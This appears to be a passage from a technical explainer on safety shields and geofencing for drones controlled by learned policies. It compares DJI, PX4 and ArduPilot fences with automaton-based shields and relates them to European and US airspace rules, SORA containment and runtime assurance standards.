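Other changes can distort the comparison in either direction. News coverage may prompt more people to report drones, while Remote ID may deter some illegal flights. A witness usually cannot tell whether the drone was a DJI model, whether its pilot had permission or whether the old system would have stopped it. The change also reached drones on different days, because pilots had to connect their apps to the internet and accept the new data.

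The staggered introduction in Europe allows a better test. Researchers could compare 2024 incident rates in countries that changed in January 2024 with those in countries that waited until January 2025. If the rate rose from 10 to 13 per 100,000 flights in the first group and from 10 to 12 in the second, only the extra 1 per 100,000 would count as a possible effect of the change. Researchers would still need flight counts, and the groups may differ in other ways, since DJI started with countries whose digital maps already met the technical standards.

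DJI could provide more direct evidence from its own records, if it keeps them. The most useful figures would be how often the old system refused a take-off and how often pilots now dismiss the warning in the same places. A high dismissal rate would not prove danger, because some of those pilots have permission to fly there, but it would show how much depends on pilots' judgement.

### PX4

PX4 has two kinds of fence. One is a cylinder around the home position, usually the take-off point, with a maximum radius and height. PX4's *Geofence* describes the other, a set of circles and polygons that the drone must stay inside or outside. Both apply in manual flight and on programmed missions.

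The operator chooses the response to a breach: no action, a warning, a hover, a return, a landing or flight termination. Termination switches off the controllers and can release a parachute. PX4 disables termination by default because it is dangerous. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* warns that the chosen action starts only after the drone has crossed the fence, so the parcel drone would do all its braking in airspace it is not allowed to enter.

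PX4 version 1.12 added a predictor that triggered the geofence early if the drone's current path would cross it (PX4, *출시 1.12*). Version 1.14 switched the predictor off by default (PX4, *Releases*).

Two unconfirmed user reports suggest how such a predictor can go wrong. In *False Geofence Trigger*, a drone accelerated inside its fence and the software falsely reported a breach. *Geofence Altitude Premature Trigger and Overshoot Loop* describes a drone that triggered a 5-metre ceiling at a height of half a metre. The software then repeatedly set a hover point above the drone, which made it climb further. The user blames a calculation that gave a stationary drone a braking distance of about 5 metres. If the user is right, the error in the flight model both caused false alarms and pushed the drone towards its ceiling.

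The current development version, which will become PX4 2.0, takes a simpler approach. It adds a "contingency geofence" at a fixed horizontal distance inside the main one, with its own milder action. The drone can hover at the inner fence and terminate its flight only if it still crosses the outer one. For a multirotor, PX4 recommends separating the fences by at least the still-air stopping distance from maximum speed, *v*²/2*a*, plus an allowance that the operator chooses for tailwind, position error and delay. In the earlier example, where wind pushes the parcel drone at 1.5 m/s², the full margin was 87.1 metres, almost 50 metres more than the basic formula gives.

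The inner fence, like any fixed margin based on full speed, would leave the parcel drone no room in its 60-metre corridor, and PX4 would reject a mission through the corridor. Limiting the drone to 9 metres per second reduces the margin to 13.5 metres and leaves a lane 33 metres wide. But the formula uses the maximum speed for the whole flight, so a four-kilometre trip would take about three minutes longer.

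The contingency fence applies only horizontally, so it doesn't trigger an early response as the drone nears the ceiling. PX4 also measures maximum altitude from the home position, so a 100-metre limit would let the parcel drone fly 150 metres above the valley floor, which is 50 metres below home.

### ArduPilot

ArduPilot offers similar fence shapes, including cylinders, circles and polygons, but handles height better. According to ArduPilot's *Fences*, minimum and maximum altitudes can be measured from sea level, home, the origin of the drone's position estimate, or the terrain below. The terrain setting would hold the parcel drone to 100 metres above the valley floor. This setting needs a terrain database, and the drone cannot arm its motors until the data are available. If the drone cannot determine its height above the terrain during flight, the software treats the fence as breached.

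These altitude limits apply everywhere, while the circles and polygons set only horizontal boundaries. An operator who wants to close the air more than 60 metres above the ground in one area must therefore close the air below it too.

An aircraft's response at the boundary depends on its type. ArduPilot's fixed-wing version can report a breach, return the aircraft to launch or fly it to a return point, according to ArduPilot's *GeoFencing*. It does not stop the aircraft before the fence, so ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences* advises operators to plan for the aircraft's path after a breach.

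The multirotor version can act earlier. In Loiter, a mode that holds position unless the pilot moves the sticks, a drone with obstacle avoidance set up normally stops before the fence. The operator can limit the acceleration used to avoid obstacles, but ArduPilot's *Simple Object Avoidance* warns that the drone may not stop in time if this limit is too low.

ArduPilot's *Object Avoidance with Dijkstra's* describes a function that also lets multirotors plan a way round fences. It builds a list of safe areas from the fences and finds the shortest path to the destination. It works on programmed missions, on the return flight and in Guided mode, in which another computer can supply the targets. If a learned policy supplied the parcel drone's targets this way, the autopilot could route the drone round the helipad instead of only stopping it. This is closer to a shield for waypoints than anything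 else in these systems, but the planner does not solve a game against the wind.

### Five differences from an automaton shield

The table compares these systems with a shield computed from a safety automaton.

| | DJI's warning zones | PX4 | ArduPilot | Automaton shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Warns the pilot but does not act | After a breach; in development, also at a fixed distance before it | After a breach; multirotors can stop or reroute earlier | Before any action that could make a breach unavoidable |
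| Dynamics | None needed for a warning | A stopping distance, which the operator sets | An acceleration limit for avoidance | Whatever the abstraction contains |
| Rules with memory | None | None for airspace | Only for its own breaches | Any rule that a safety automaton can express |
| Data updates | Download through the app | Upload of a new fence plan | Upload of a new fence list | New zones require a new computation |
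| Who can override it | The pilot | A pilot who changes flight mode | A pilot with a fence switch | Not the policy; a person only if the designer allows it |

The shield's timing advantage depends on its model. Most of the shields described earlier use abstractions that leave out speed. At a straight fence, a drone with such a shield is less safe than an ArduPilot multirotor that brakes in time.

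PX4 reports its fence status as three yes-or-no checks, for distance, altitude and the fence plan, according to its *GeofenceResult (UORB message)*. These checks can express "never enter the circle" but not "leave within three steps". ArduPilot has a little memory, in that it creates a backup fence 20 metres further out after a multirotor crosses a fence. If the parcel drone began to brake only at the first fence, it would cross the second before it stopped.

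Some no-fly zones last only a few hours. *Prohibition of drone flights on 6th and 7th of June 2026*, from Luxembourg's Directorate of Civil Aviation, closed one circle with a radius of one kilometre from 10:00 to 16:00 and another from 15:00 to 17:00. The fences that PX4 and ArduPilot document have shapes and heights but no start or end times, so an operator would have to load and remove each circle at the right time.

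Uploading a new fence during flight can also fail when the drone needs it. PX4 rejects any fence that the drone would breach immediately. If the fire zone came to include the parcel drone's position, PX4 would keep the old fence and would not instruct the drone to leave. Rejecting the upload avoids triggering a drastic action such as flight termination, but an automaton that gave the drone a deadline for leaving would handle the case better.

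The pilot's power to override matters less when a learned policy is flying, because the policy would not normally use the switches on the controller. However, ArduPilot also accepts a radio-protocol command that turns its fences off, so a designer should make sure that the computer running the policy cannot send that command. ArduPilot's pages are inconsistent about how far a human pilot can override a breach. According to one, multirotors do not allow the pilot to change mode while outside the fence, but another describes how to regain control by changing mode twice. Outside software can also undermine a restriction. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* that DJI warned in October 2026 about a pirated flight app that defeats flight bans.

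An operator can use an autopilot's fence as a backup for a shield, but the two need compatible margins. In the crosswind example, a shield that tracks sideways speed let the parcel drone fly within 3.1 metres of the corridor's edge. A PX4 contingency fence with a 13.5-metre margin would interrupt that flight even though the shield had correctly classified it as safe. An outer fence on the legal boundary would not interfere and could still respond if the shield failed. But it would rely on the autopilot's position estimate, so it could not replace an independent monitor such as NASA's Safeguard.

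## Airspace rules and traffic management

A shield enforces only the limits its designer specifies, and for a drone most of those come from aviation law. The law also assigns duties to the operator and the services that distribute airspace data. If any of them sends the drone a wrong or late boundary, the shield will enforce it anyway.

### European categories and zones

The main European regulation on drone flights, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), divides them into three categories by risk. "Open" flights need no prior approval. "Specific" flights normally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and "certified" flights need a certified aircraft and operator. In the open category, the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay in the pilot's sight, and remain within 120 metres of the closest point of the earth's surface.

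The parcel drone flies four kilometres, out of its pilot's sight, so it belongs in the specific category. The authority lists the drone's approved locations and operating conditions in its operational authorisation, so a shield designer should start from that document. Under the regulation, "autonomous operation" means a flight in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, so a drone flown by a learned policy is not legally autonomous if a pilot can take over.

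Each member state can define geographical zones for safety, security, privacy or environmental reasons. It may ban drones from a zone, set conditions, require a flight authorisation, or admit only drones with certain equipment. It must publish the zones and their periods of validity in a common digital format. A ban becomes a keep-out geofence, but an environmental condition such as a noise limit does not define positions to avoid, so someone must first translate it into a speed or height limit.

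Some drones also need geo-awareness. The European Commission defines this as a function that detects a potential breach of airspace limits and alerts the pilot, who must then act. The definition doesn't include blocking flight, which is why DJI could replace its blocks with warnings. A shield can correct the policy's commands without alerting the pilot, so the designer has to add an alert to provide geo-awareness.

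The British version of *UAS Operations in the Open and Specific Categories* (2020) requires a class C1 drone flying in the lowest-risk subcategory to have its geo-awareness switched on and up to date. An operator with an old map breaks this rule even if the drone never enters a zone. Britain has since replaced the "C" in its class names with "UK", according to the *Explanatory Note* to its amending regulations. For the EU, CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026) includes a geo-awareness standard, EN 4709-003, that gives manufacturers a recognised way to show compliance.

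U-space adds traffic management. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for U-space* describe it as airspace, within certain geographical zones, where operators may fly only if they use certain services. The four mandatory services are geo-awareness, flight authorisation, traffic information and network identification. Geo-awareness gives a shield its zones, and flight authorisation gives it the label *cleared* in the corridor rule. Requirements for managing information-security risks have also applied in U-space since 22 February 2026. These matter because a forged message could make a shield treat a closed zone as open as easily as a genuine one could.

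### The 400-foot rule and Part 108

Most commercial drone flights in the United States take place under Part 107 of the aviation regulations. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* gives the height limit as 400 feet above the ground, except near structures, where the drone must stay within 400 feet of the structure's highest part.

The European exception is much narrower. According to the European Commission, a drone within 50 metres of an artificial obstacle taller than 105 metres may, on request, fly up to 15 metres above it. Next to a 150-metre mast, the ceiling is therefore 165 metres in Europe and about 272 metres in the United States. A designer who adapts an American shield for Europe has to replace both the exception and the basic limit, which differs slightly because 400 feet is 121.9 metres.

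Part 107 pilots need authorization to fly in controlled airspace around airports, which they can get through LAANC. Most drones must also broadcast Remote ID. A shield can check that the broadcast is on, but the broadcast does not keep a drone out of a zone.

Drone flights beyond visual line of sight still depend on what NBAA's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025) calls "a web of waivers and exemptions". The FAA (2025) proposed a replacement, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, and the proposal drew more than a million comments. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July 2026, and the legal deadline is 7 December. A Transportation Department official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* expects the final rule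 to be very close to the proposal.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* summarises that proposal. Drones would fly at or below 400 feet above ground level, within boundaries that the operator draws and the FAA approves. Operators would have to check official notices of flight restrictions along the route and report malfunctions that lead to flights into unauthorized areas. A shield's log of blocked actions and breaches would be useful for those reports.

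Flight coordinators would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Industry groups object that the proposal effectively rules out direct manual control, because coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems (DLA Piper, 2025). This arrangement suits a learned policy behind a shield. But if a coordinator orders an immediate landing and the nearest clear ground is inside the helipad's circle, the shield would block the order unless the designer has given emergency commands priority.

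### Errors in measuring height

Both the European and the American limits are measured from the ground, but they treat slopes differently. CAA's *GM1 UAS.OPEN.010 General Provisions*, British guidance on the 120-metre rule, defines the limit as the distance to the closest point of the earth's surface and "not a 'vertical height'". A drone 130 metres vertically above a 30-degree slope is only 113 metres from the hillside, so it complies.

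A shield that measures vertical height would block some legal flights, but with an accurate terrain map it would never allow an illegal one, because the closest ground can't be further away than the ground directly below. This simplification is most restrictive at cliffs. A drone that flies off a plateau at a height of 60 metres stays within the legal distance of the closest ground for about another 100 metres, but its vertical height may jump to 260 metres as it crosses the edge, so the shield would turn it back there.

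Errors that let a drone fly too high are more serious. The CAA warns that the height limit is not measured from the top of a building, so a drone that measures its height from a rooftop launch point can exceed the limit, like the parcel drone over its valley.

Under the guidance, most operators are expected to use satellite height, and those who use a barometer should understand how pressure and temperature affect it. Near sea level, air pressure falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 metres of height. If the weather raises the pressure by 3 hectopascals after calibration, the drone's reading is about 25 metres too low, and the shield lets it fly 25 metres too high. Heat has a smaller effect. At 30 °C, a drone that reads 120 metres above the calibration point is actually about 126 metres above it.

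Satellite receivers calculate height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the earth, whereas terrain maps usually give elevation above sea level. In Britain, sea level lies roughly 50 metres above the ellipsoid, so if a program omits the conversion, the drone appears 50 metres too high and the shield becomes far too strict. In much of the United States, sea level lies about 30 metres below the ellipsoid, so the same mistake lets the drone fly 30 metres above the legal limit, a danger that a test in Britain would not reveal.

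### A temporary restriction on its way to the drone

The fire beside the railway shows how a restriction can reach a drone too late. Suppose that at 14:00:00 the authority publishes a zone that takes effect at 14:02:00. The message then passes through several systems, with these invented delays:

| Step | Delay | Time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic service makes its next check for new zones | up to 30 s | 14:00:30 |
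| The service sends the zone to the operator | 5 s | 14:00:35 |
| The operator's computer checks the data and radios them to the drone | 15 s | 14:00:50 |
| The drone computes a new shield | 20 s | 14:01:10 |

The delays take up 70 seconds of the two minutes' notice, leaving 50 seconds, in which the drone can fly 750 metres. If the radio link also drops for a minute, the new shield starts working ten seconds after the zone takes effect. By then, the old shield may have let the policy fly the drone 150 metres further into the zone.

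A late message can also cause a drone to miss a deadline. Suppose the authority gives drones 30 seconds to leave once the zone is active. If the message arrives ten seconds late and the drone's automaton starts its 30-second countdown then, it allows the drone to leave as late as 40 seconds after activation. The automaton should subtract the delay and start the countdown at 20. It can calculate the delay from the published period of validity, provided that the drone's clock agrees with the authority's.

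Silence is harder to interpret, because the drone receives no new zones both when none exist and when the link has failed. The service can solve this by regularly confirming that its list is complete. Let *a* be the age of the drone's last complete list, *c* the time it needs to cross a stretch of airspace, and *N* the minimum notice that the authority gives. The drone can safely enter if

*a* + *c* ≤ *N*.

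The parcel drone needs 67 seconds to fly the last kilometre at 15 metres per second. If its list of zones is 30 seconds old when it enters, the list will be 97 seconds old when it reaches the end. New zones are guaranteed to be announced at least 120 seconds before they take effect, so none that the drone hasn't heard of can take effect during the flight, even if the link fails as it enters. If the list is already one minute old, the total is 127 seconds and the drone has to wait. This check doesn't help if the authority can close airspace without notice, as it may have to do for a rescue helicopter. The drone then needs an exit rule, and any time spent recomputing the shield delays its exit.

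The American proposal would assign much of this work to automated data service providers. The FAA says an operator could hire one or act as its own provider. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, their tasks include watching for potential collisions and checking that drones keep to their flight plans.

The second task can conflict with a shield. If the shield sends the parcel drone around the fire, the drone leaves its planned route and may enter airspace reserved for another flight. The specification therefore has to include the edge of the approved volume as a keep-in geofence. If every route around the fire leaves that volume, the drone should hold or land where that is legal until the service approves a new plan.

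### Which rules an automaton can enforce

An automaton can enforce a rule only if the drone's software can determine at each step whether the rule's labels are true. Airspace rules differ widely in how well they meet this condition.

| Rule | What the shield needs | Can an automaton enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a prohibited zone | Position and a map | Yes |
| Stay below 120 metres or 400 feet | Height and a terrain map | Yes |
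| Obey a zone only during its period of validity | Position, a map and a clock | Yes |
| Enter a zone only with authorisation | A message from the authority or service | Yes, if the message is genuine and current |
| Obey a new temporary restriction | An updated map | Yes, once the data arrive |
| Yield to aircraft that broadcast their position (proposed Part 108) | A receiver and a model of the other aircraft | Partly |
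| Keep a safe distance from people | Judgement of what is safe | Only through a stricter substitute |
| Avoid flying over assemblies of people | Judgement of what counts as an assembly | Only through a stricter substitute |

A rule with an exact number can still require judgement. In one open subcategory, *UAS Operations in the Open and Specific Categories* sets a horizontal distance of at least 30 metres from uninvolved persons. The European Commission defines these as people who are not participating in the operation or do not know the operator's safety instructions. A camera can detect people, but not whether they know the instructions. The designer can instead treat everyone as uninvolved, which restricts the drone more but keeps it legal if the camera misses nobody.

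Assemblies of people are defined even less precisely. In Europe, a gathering counts as an assembly if it is so dense that people cannot move away. The American proposal leaves the term undefined, and AOPA notes that a beach or picnic area could qualify, depending on how many people are there. Software cannot determine whether a particular picnic counts as an assembly, though an operator could bar its drones from every beach in summer as a precaution.

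The FAA's *Designation*, a US proposal from May 2026, combines all three kinds of rule. It describes how owners of critical infrastructure could request drone flight restrictions over fixed sites. The FAA stresses that a restriction would be a legal designation and would not itself create a geofence. Congress included railway facilities among the eligible sites, so a drone flying above a railway could encounter such a restriction.

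Operators under several existing or proposed sets of rules could still cross a standard restriction. They would have to broadcast Remote ID, notify the site, and cross in the shortest practicable time. The first two conditions fit a short formula:

G (¬*site* ∨ (*broadcasting* ∧ *notified*)).

The drone can check *broadcasting* itself, but the operator's system has to supply *notified*. The designer also has to choose a time limit for "shortest practicable", because the proposal doesn't give one. If the site is 300 metres wide, a drone flying at 15 metres per second needs 20 seconds to cross it. The designer might add ten seconds for wind and set the counter to 30. The automaton would enforce that limit exactly, but the FAA could still decide that a 28-second crossing was too slow on a calm day.

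A special restriction, for more sensitive sites, would require permission from the responsible government agency and approval from the FAA. This restriction is stricter but easier to automate, because both conditions are yes-or-no facts.

### Containment in a SORA assessment

For flights in the specific category, European authorities usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation regulators. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) introduces SORA 2.5, the latest version. SORA's containment step determines how reliably the drone must stay within its planned airspace.

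The European Commission defines the spaces involved, and each has a counterpart in a shielded drone:

| Space | Purpose | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Normal flight | The policy flies and the shield permits safe actions |
| Contingency volume | Airspace around it for contingency procedures | A backup manoeuvre brings the drone back or lands it |
| Ground risk buffer | Ground around both volumes, to protect people if the drone leaves them | An independent system ends the flight |

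The flight geography and the contingency volume together form the operational volume. A shield treats being outside the operational volume as the bad state. If the city admits the parcel drone only to the 60-metre corridor, both volumes must fit inside it, so a 10-metre contingency strip on each side leaves 40 metres for normal flight. According to EASA, since version 2.5 operators account for the drone's total position and path-following error in the contingency volume instead of the flight geography. The ground risk buffer lies outside the corridor. If this drone lost power at a height of 80 metres, it would travel 61 metres horizontally before hitting the ground, even without wind, so the buffer must extend at least that far on both sides of the corridor.

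The evidence an operator must provide depends on the required level of robustness. At the low level, a declaration is enough, although the authority may inspect the evidence later. At the medium level, the declaration must refer to the evidence, and an operator who does not follow a method published by EASA should submit the evidence itself. At the high level, the authority or a third party checks the evidence before the flight is authorised. Containment at the high level also requires a design verification report from EASA. For drones lighter than 250 grams, containment is always at the low level.

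For its stricter "enhanced" containment, the previous version, SORA 2.0, required the probability of leaving the operational volume to be below 10<sup>−4</sup> per flight hour, or less than once in 10,000 hours. EASA describes 2.0 as more conservative than 2.5 in some containment cases, so this figure may no longer apply, but it gives an idea of the scale.

An operator would need about 30,000 flight hours without a departure to demonstrate such a rate with 95% confidence from flights alone. The Safeguard tests by Geuther and colleagues lasted about four hours in total. Even four hours without a departure would show only that the rate is below 0.75 per hour.

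A shield's proof can replace much of this testing, but only for departures caused by the policy. The remaining risk is at most the sum of the other causes:

λ<sub>exit</sub> ≤ λ<sub>wind</sub> + λ<sub>position</sub> + λ<sub>data</sub> + λ<sub>equipment</sub>,

where each λ is the rate per hour at which that cause takes the drone outside. If wind beyond the disturbance bound does so once in 20,000 hours, and a position error once in 20,000 hours, those two causes already add up to 10<sup>−4</sup>. There is nothing left for late airspace data or a failed motor, however good the shield is.

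Enhanced containment under SORA 2.0 also ruled out designs in which a single failure could take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. A shield and an autopilot that share one satellite receiver would not meet this requirement if a false position could make both fail. A separate monitor such as Safeguard addresses that failure.

### A shield's proof as evidence for approval

Aviation authorities traditionally approve software by examining how its developers specified, wrote and tested it. This is difficult for a neural network, because no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "stay out of the circle". Runtime assurance moves most of the burden of approval to a simpler component. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes an architecture in which a trusted monitor watches a complex function and switches to a trusted recovery function when safety is at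 risk.

A post-shield fits this architecture well. The learned policy is the complex function, the shield is the monitor, and the replacement action comes from the recovery function. A pre-shield fits less well because it restricts the policy to a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so a designer would probably add a final check that the chosen action is on that list.

The monitor still has to be trustworthy despite the size of its table, which has 240 million states. Checking the finished table is easier than computing it. An independently written program can go through the table once and confirm that it meets the conditions of the correctness proof, without solving the game again. An authority could then rely on this short checker without having to trust the synthesis program.

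A calculation of this kind cannot show that the abstraction covers the real drone, so the operator needs flight data on braking, delays, position errors and wind, and evidence that the airspace map is correct. A standard architecture helps to organise this evidence, but the operator still has to collect it.

In Europe, an operator could include the proof in the evidence for containment. For high-level containment, EASA would examine it as part of the design verification. In the United States, Part 108 would replace traditional airworthiness certificates with a process based on industry consensus standards, according to the FAA. If the FAA accepted F3269 as one of those standards, a manufacturer could base its case on the monitor instead of the neural network.

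The American route relies heavily on the manufacturer's declaration of compliance. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* asks who would validate that declaration, and to what standard. This matters especially for shields, because a reviewer who checks only the mathematics would miss a disturbance bound that the manufacturer set too low.

It is unclear whether any regulator has accepted a shield's proof as evidence of compliance. EASA's explanatory note and the FAA's fact sheet mention neither shields nor mathematical proofs, but both are summaries, and an authority could have accepted such a proof in an individual application without announcing it. An operator who wants to rely on a proof should therefore agree with the authority beforehand on which assumptions need flight data and how much.
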